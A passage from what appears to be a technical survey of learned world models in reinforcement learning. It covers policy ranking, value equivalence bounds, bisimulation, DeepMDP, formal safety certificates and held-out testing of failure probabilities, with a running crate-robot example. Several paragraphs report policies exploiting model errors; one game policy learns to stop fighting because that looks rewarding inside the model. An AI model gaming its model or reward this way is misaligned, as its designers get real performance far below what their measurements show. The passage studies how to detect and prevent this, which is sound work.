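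The test used 45 policies on each of two simulated robots, a cheetah and a walker, over 500 steps. The rank correlation between model and environment was 0.96 for the cheetah and 0.80 for the walker, which means that the model put about 2 and 10 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. For the walker, the rate was 4 per cent for policies from the same training run and 19 per cent for policies from runs with different random seeds. Choosing the policy with the highest predicted value also became riskier for the walker as the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32, because a larger pool is more likely to include a policy that the model badly overrates. The larger pool did no harm for the cheetah.

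Video models have given similarly good rankings. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, ranked eight robot policies accurately with a model whose predicted success rates were too low. Its measure of ranking error weights each misranked pair by the real difference in success, so, like a tolerance, it gives little weight to mistakes between policies that perform similarly. The model in *PrimeSim* (2026) put eight policies in exactly the right order, but their true success rates were widely spread, from 29 to 85 per cent. A comparison model underrated the three strongest by 12 to 18 points, which is a serious fault when the purpose is to find the best policy. Policies with closer success rates are harder to rank. In *AnyRank* (2026), the overall correlation for seven robot policies was high, but it depended on one outlier,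 and the model predicted the order of the other six only weakly.

Ranking existing policies is also an easier test for a model than optimisation, which can change a policy until it reaches the model's errors. Ariq and Ahmad took ten policies per robot and trained them further inside the fixed model. The inversion rates were 0.30 for the cheetah and 0.20 for the walker, and average real returns fell. Predicted returns also fell, but by less, so the training had not systematically found policies whose returns the model overestimated. In some cases the predictions missed the decline. One cheetah policy's real return dropped from 329 to 150, while its predicted return rose from 372 to 373.

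*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) reports a clearer case of exploitation, in which a policy for a team battle game was trained entirely inside a learned model. Its wins in the real game rose to about 30 in 60, then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates, and this happened repeatedly. The policy was learning to stop fighting, which looked attractive inside the model. None of the quantities measured inside the model tracked the collapse. The model predicted the right number of fallen towers on its original training games, but 1.79 times the actual number on the policy's own games.

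Kieto stopped the collapse by retraining the model on the policy's latest real games, removing a penalty for dying, and keeping the policy close to the version that had won most in reality. The final policy won 70 per cent of its real games from one side of the map and none from the other, where the standard opponent also loses every game against itself.

Planning over a short horizon can avoid much of the problem. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on the one task where it compared them in detail, swinging a two-link arm upright. Its planner looks a few steps ahead and replans after every action, so errors have little time to build up.

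Another approach is to repair the model where a planner is likely to exploit it. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, show a judge two imagined sequences and ask which is more physically realistic, concentrating on states where several networks disagree. With 1,600 comparisons, the share of correctly predicted transitions in a 10 × 10 maze rose from 88 to 97 per cent. The method can miss errors that all the networks share. It would also use comparisons to correct harmless errors in a value-fitted model, since a judge would reject the diagonal moves in Grimm and colleagues' four-rooms model even though they leave every fitted value correct.

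## When accuracy for one property carries over to another

The altered crate model, in which slow driving never drops a wobbling load, predicted distance travelled exactly but ranked two policies in the wrong order for safety. The definitions of value equivalence limit how wrong a model's predictions can be for a property it was not fitted to, such as safety in this example. These limits take a few lines to derive because averaging is linear.

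### Distance from the fitted functions

Fix a state and an action, and write P h for the true average of a function h over the next states and P̂ h for the model's average. Suppose the model averages every function in some list correctly. It is then also right about every combination g of those functions and a constant. For any other function h, therefore,

P h − P̂ h = P(h − g) − P̂(h − g)

Each average on the right lies between −‖h − g‖ and ‖h − g‖, where ‖h − g‖ is the largest difference between h and g in any state. Choosing the best g gives

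|P h − P̂ h| ≤ 2 d(h)

where d(h) is the smallest possible ‖h − g‖, the distance from h to the span of the fitted functions and constants. Grimm and colleagues proved the case d(h) = 0, in which h lies in the span.

In the earlier example, the model predicted M (worth 5) instead of an even chance of G (worth 10) or F (a failure worth 0). The best approximation to the failure indicator is 0.75 − 0.1V:

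| | G | M | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure indicator h | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| g = 0.75 − 0.1V | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| h − g | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

No other combination comes closer to the indicator. The average of any g over G and F equals its value at M, but the indicator averages 0.5 over G and F and is 0 at M, so g must differ from the indicator by at least 0.25 in at least one state. The bound is 0.5, which equals the model's error in the failure probability.

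A designer can compute d(h) before training, since it depends only on the functions. If F had a value of −90, the distance would fall to 0.025 and the bound to 0.05. The largest possible error in that environment is 0.026. For the crate robot, the drop indicator lies 0.067 from the span of the careful policy's value function and constants. If a model is exact on that value function, its error in a next-step drop probability is therefore at most 0.13. The altered model's error is 0.1.

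If the model misplaces only a share δ of the probability, the bound becomes 2δ d(h). For slow driving with a wobbling load, the altered model misplaces 0.746 of the probability, so the bound is 0.1, which equals the actual error. If the model is also wrong about the fitted functions, each error adds to the bound in proportion to that function's coefficient in g. An error of 0.5 in the expected value of G, M and F would add 0.05.

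### Failure within a fixed number of steps

Fix a policy, and let f_t(s) be the probability that the system fails within t steps of state s. The function f₀ is the failure indicator. After that,

f_{t+1}(s) = 1 if s is a failure, and (P f_t)(s) otherwise

where P now averages over the policy's actions as well as the next states. The model's version, f̂_t, starts from the same f₀ and uses P̂. In any state that is not a failure,

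f_{t+1} − f̂_{t+1} = (P − P̂) f_t + P̂ (f_t − f̂_t)

The first term is the model's one-step error on f_t. Let e_t be its largest size in any state. The second term averages the error from the previous round, so it cannot exceed that error's largest size. Since f₀ and f̂₀ agree,

largest error in f̂_H ≤ e₀ + e₁ + … + e_{H−1}

Fitting the failure indicator makes e₀ zero and leaves the other terms alone. Take the crate model that has the correct chance of a drop on the next step but never lets a steady load start to wobble. Under the careful policy:

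| t | f_t, steady | f_t, wobbling | One-step error e_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.109 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.117 | 0.009 |

The errors add up to 0.037, which is exactly the true probability that a steady load drops within five steps. The model predicts 0. Over 50 steps, the true probability is 0.36 and the model still predicts 0, although none of its one-step errors exceeds 0.01.

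Each e_t is at most 2 d(f_t), so the fitted functions need to approximate all of f₀ to f_{H−1}. Alternatively, the model can be accurate everywhere. Every f_t lies between 0 and 1, so it is within 0.5 of a constant, and a model that misplaces at most a share δ of the probability has a total error of at most Hδ. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 over 50 steps, δ must be at most 0.0002.

### Four changes of question

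People who reuse a model usually change the policy, the reward, the statistic of the return or the horizon. Each change has its own guarantee and its own counterexample:

| Change | What carries over exactly | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | One-step averages of the fitted functions, if the policy mixes fitted policies state by state | The altered crate model overvalues always driving slowly |
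| New reward or constraint | Values of weighted sums of the fitted rewards, for the fitted policies | The altered crate model predicts distance correctly and no drops under the careful policy |
| New statistic of the same return | Increasing functions of the mean | The one-state model has the right mean for every policy and no variance |
| New horizon | Multiples of k steps, for an order-k equivalent model whose function set is closed under Bellman updates | The shuttle that never moves has the right two-step updates and the wrong one-step updates |

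Changing the policy changes the value function as well as the actions. The altered crate model correctly averages the careful policy's value function for both speeds in every state, so any error for the policy of always driving slowly comes from its value function rather than its actions. That function is 10 for a steady load and 9.1 for a wobbling one, and it lies 0.22 from the fitted span. The expected next-state value can therefore be wrong by up to 0.44, and the policy's total value by up to 0.9 × 0.44 / 0.1, or about 4. The actual error is 0.9. If the data don't include the new policy's actions, this bound no longer holds, which is consistent with the errors He and colleagues measured in MuZero.

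For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, both in the environment and in the model. A model with the right discounted distance and the right discounted drop probability therefore also has the right value when the reward is distance minus 50 per drop, or minus any other penalty per drop. A designer can change the penalty without refitting the model. However, the new penalty may make a different policy best, in which case the policy changes as well as the reward.

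Kastner and colleagues ruled out a general guarantee for risk measures other than functions of the mean. A correct mean still limits the chance of a bad outcome if it is close to the largest possible return. Let G_max be that largest return. The average shortfall from G_max is at least the chance of a return of c or less times G_max − c, so

probability of a return of c or less ≤ (G_max − mean) / (G_max − c)

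The careful policy averages 17.8 out of a possible 20, so at most 22 per cent of its runs can return 10 or less. The true share is between 5 and 6 per cent. In the one-state example, the mean is 0 and the largest return is 2. The same formula then gives an upper bound of 56 per cent on the share of returns below −1.6, while the true share is 10 per cent. Fitting the mean therefore gives some protection against low returns when a system normally does almost as well as possible, and much less when its results vary widely.

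Changing the discount factor also changes the horizon. The shuttle earns 1 each time it leaves stop A, and the stationary model matches its values at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, the true values are 1.33 at A and 0.67 at B, but the model gives 1.05 and 0.95. Grimm and colleagues define proper value equivalence for one discount factor, so their theory gives no guarantee at another. The safe horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers a range of horizons, but it requires a model with very little misplaced probability.

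### Requirements that protect many properties at once

A designer who cannot list the future questions can require a stricter kind of equivalence. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading into each group of bisimilar states. In the crate example, states with the same load are bisimilar whether the lamp is lit or unlit. No two of the outcomes G, M and F are bisimilar, because their values differ. A bisimilar model therefore could not replace an even chance of G or F with M.

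If a model merges only bisimilar states and the reward is a fixed function of the state and action, every sequence of rewards has the same probability in the model as in the environment, for any policy that acts alike in bisimilar states. The model is therefore accurate for new policies of that kind and for any statistic of the return over any horizon. This accuracy carries over to a new constraint only if the constraint also treats bisimilar states alike. For example, if dropping a crate on the floor and dropping it on someone's foot both end the task without further reward, the resulting states are bisimilar and a model may merge them. That model can't be used to check a constraint against dropping crates on feet.

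Bisimulation is all or nothing, since a tiny difference in reward separates two states completely. The bisimulation metric d̃ measures how different they are. It is the solution of

d̃(s₁, s₂) = max_a [(1 − γ) |r(s₁, a) − r(s₂, a)| + γ W(s₁, s₂, a)]

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions, with d̃ itself as the distance between states. The optimal values of two states differ by at most d̃/(1 − γ). If one state earns 1 forever and another 0.9 forever, d̃ is 0.1. With γ = 0.9 their values are 10 and 9, so the bound is exact.

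Computing this metric takes too long in large problems. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, replaced it with two losses that a neural network can minimise. One is the error in the reward predicted from the latent state. The other is the Wasserstein distance between the model's next latent state and the encoding of the true next state. If these are at most L_R and L_P for every state and action, then

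|Q − Q̄| ≤ (L_R + γ K L_P) / (1 − γ)

Q and Q̄ are the true and modelled values of taking an action and then following a policy. The bound holds for every policy that acts on the latent state and whose value in the model changes by at most K per unit of latent distance. Gelada and colleagues also proved that if both losses are zero and the latent dynamics are smooth enough, states that map to the same latent state are bisimilar.

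The transition loss doesn't depend on the reward, so the bound also covers a new constraint computable from the latent state. But constraints on failure tend to have a large K. With γ = 0.9 and L_P = 0.01, a smooth reward with K = 5 and L_R = 0.01 gives a value error of at most 0.55. If the failure probability jumps from 0 to 1 across a latent distance of 0.1, K is at least 10 and the bound is at least 0.9, which is almost useless for a probability. In experiments, the method recovered the simple structure behind image observations in an artificial environment and improved a standard agent's play in Atari games. These results support using the method to learn representations but do not test the bound for new constraints.

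Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, built safety properties into the requirement. A designer attaches labels such as "dropped" to states, and the encoder copies the labels into reserved bits of a discrete latent code. Two states with different labels can then never share a code. If L_P is the average share of next-state probability that the latent model misplaces while the policy runs, the average error in the discounted probability of reaching a labelled state is at most

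γ L_P / (1 − γ)

The same bound applies to the probability of reaching a safe destination without passing through a failure. A designer can run the small latent model through a model checker, a program that computes such probabilities exactly, and then add the bound as a margin. Giving "crate on foot" its own label would keep injuries separate from other drops.

Training maximises a bound on likelihood, which doesn't guarantee a small L_P, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate the error from a run of the policy. For each step, they take 1 minus the probability that the latent model assigned to the latent state that came next, then average over the run. About 22,000 steps are enough to estimate this to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, if the steps behave like independent draws from the policy's long-run distribution.

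This estimate is an upper bound on L_P, and in a random environment it can be far too high. When the crate robot drives slowly with a wobbling load, a perfect model gives the observed next state a probability of 0.9 nine times in ten and 0.1 otherwise. The estimate is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, although the true error is zero. The estimate is also 0.18 for a steady load under the careful policy. With γ = 0.9, the margin is about 1.6, which is larger than any probability. The certificate is therefore most useful when the latent dynamics are nearly deterministic.

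The guarantee also bounds only the average error over the states the policy visits. In a state the policy visits once in a thousand steps, the error can be a thousand times the average. If a new policy visits each state and action at most C times as often as the old one, the model's average one-step error under the new policy is at most C times as large.

### What broad competence implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must encode an accurate transition model in its policy.

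Their goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if it achieves every goal of depth up to n with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. For a fully observed environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that doesn't act at random, anyone who can query the agent can estimate each transition probability p with an error of at most

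√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof infers a transition probability from the bets an optimal agent makes. Suppose the agent must drive slowly with a wobbling load 20 times, with a 0.1 chance of a drop each time, and somebody restacks the crates after every drop. With its first action, the agent bets on either at most k drops or more than k. The chance of at most one drop is 0.39, and the chance of at most two is 0.68, so an optimal agent bets on "more than k" when k is 1 and on "at most k" when k is 2. The switch at 2 out of 20 reveals the drop probability of 0.1.

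An agent that planned with the altered crate model would fail this test. If it had to bet on whether there would be any drops in 20 slow steps, it would bet on none and win only 12 per cent of the time. Measuring how well it covers distance would not reveal the problem. This result is consistent with the fact that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as models are fitted to more policies and functions.

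Relative to the probability being estimated, the error bound is loosest for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.045 for a probability of 0.1. For a probability of 0.001, it can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. Guaranteeing that rare probability to within half its value would require a depth of about 8,900. Richens and colleagues note that a less than perfect agent may not need to learn unlikely transitions at all. They also prove that an agent optimal only for immediate outcomes need not encode any information about the transition probabilities.

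The experiment used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the worst-case bound trivial. The average error in the recovered model still fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. The theorem concerns what the whole policy encodes, so it doesn't imply that a particular component, such as MuZero's dynamics network, contains an accurate model or that the agent plans with one.

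*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that do not observe the full state. It also shows that, for agents that do not act at random, choices between just two sequences are enough, and the error then falls faster, in proportion to (log n)/n. The extension to hidden states requires goals that refer to those states. If the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. For example, it could meet every goal about what a camera shows without learning whether an opaque bottle contains rice.

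### Testing each property on held-out transitions

Most users have neither a bisimilar model nor an agent that has mastered thousands of goals. They can still test the particular property they need. The H-step derivation also works with the two models' roles exchanged:

f_{t+1} − f̂_{t+1} = (P − P̂) f̂_t + P (f_t − f̂_t)

The one-step errors now involve f̂_t, which the user can compute from the model, instead of the unknown f_t. This leads to a practical test:

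1. State the property, the policy and the horizon, and label failures in the data.
2. Compute f̂₀ to f̂_{H−1} in the model.
3. On transitions that played no part in training, compare the average of f̂_t at the recorded next state with the average that the model predicts.
4. If the two differ too much for some t, add that function to the loss, refit, recompute the functions and test again on fresh transitions.

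The crate model in which a steady load never wobbles can be tested on 1,000 held-out steps of fast driving with a steady load. None of these steps ends in a drop, so the model passes at t = 0. About 100 end in a wobble, where f̂₁ is 0.1, so the recorded average of f̂₁ is about 0.01, while the model predicts 0. The standard error is about 0.001, so the test detects the fault even though no drop from a steady load was recorded.

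Long horizons need far more data. By a standard inequality, 10,000 independent transitions are enough to estimate the average of one function between 0 and 1 to within 0.014 with 95 per cent confidence. Over 50 steps, margins of that size add up to 0.7. If complete runs are safe and practical, it is better to count failures directly. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failures, the failure probability is below 0.001 with the same confidence. That result holds only for the policy, horizon and starting conditions of those runs.

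An average can also hide a large error in a rare situation, as happened with the maze filter and the block, so users should run the comparison separately for each type of hazard and each important region of the state space. If the overlap is high, they need a better encoder before they refit the transition probabilities.

How the recorded actions were chosen also matters. Yu and colleagues distinguish predicting what usually follows an action in the data from predicting what would follow if someone intervened to set the action. Suppose a human driver slows down on hearing the crates creak, and the robot has no microphone. Slow steps in the record will then end in drops more often than slow steps the robot chooses. A model can match held-out records from that driver perfectly and still overestimate the danger of driving slowly. Some of the held-out steps should therefore come from trials in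 which the experimenter set the speed at random.
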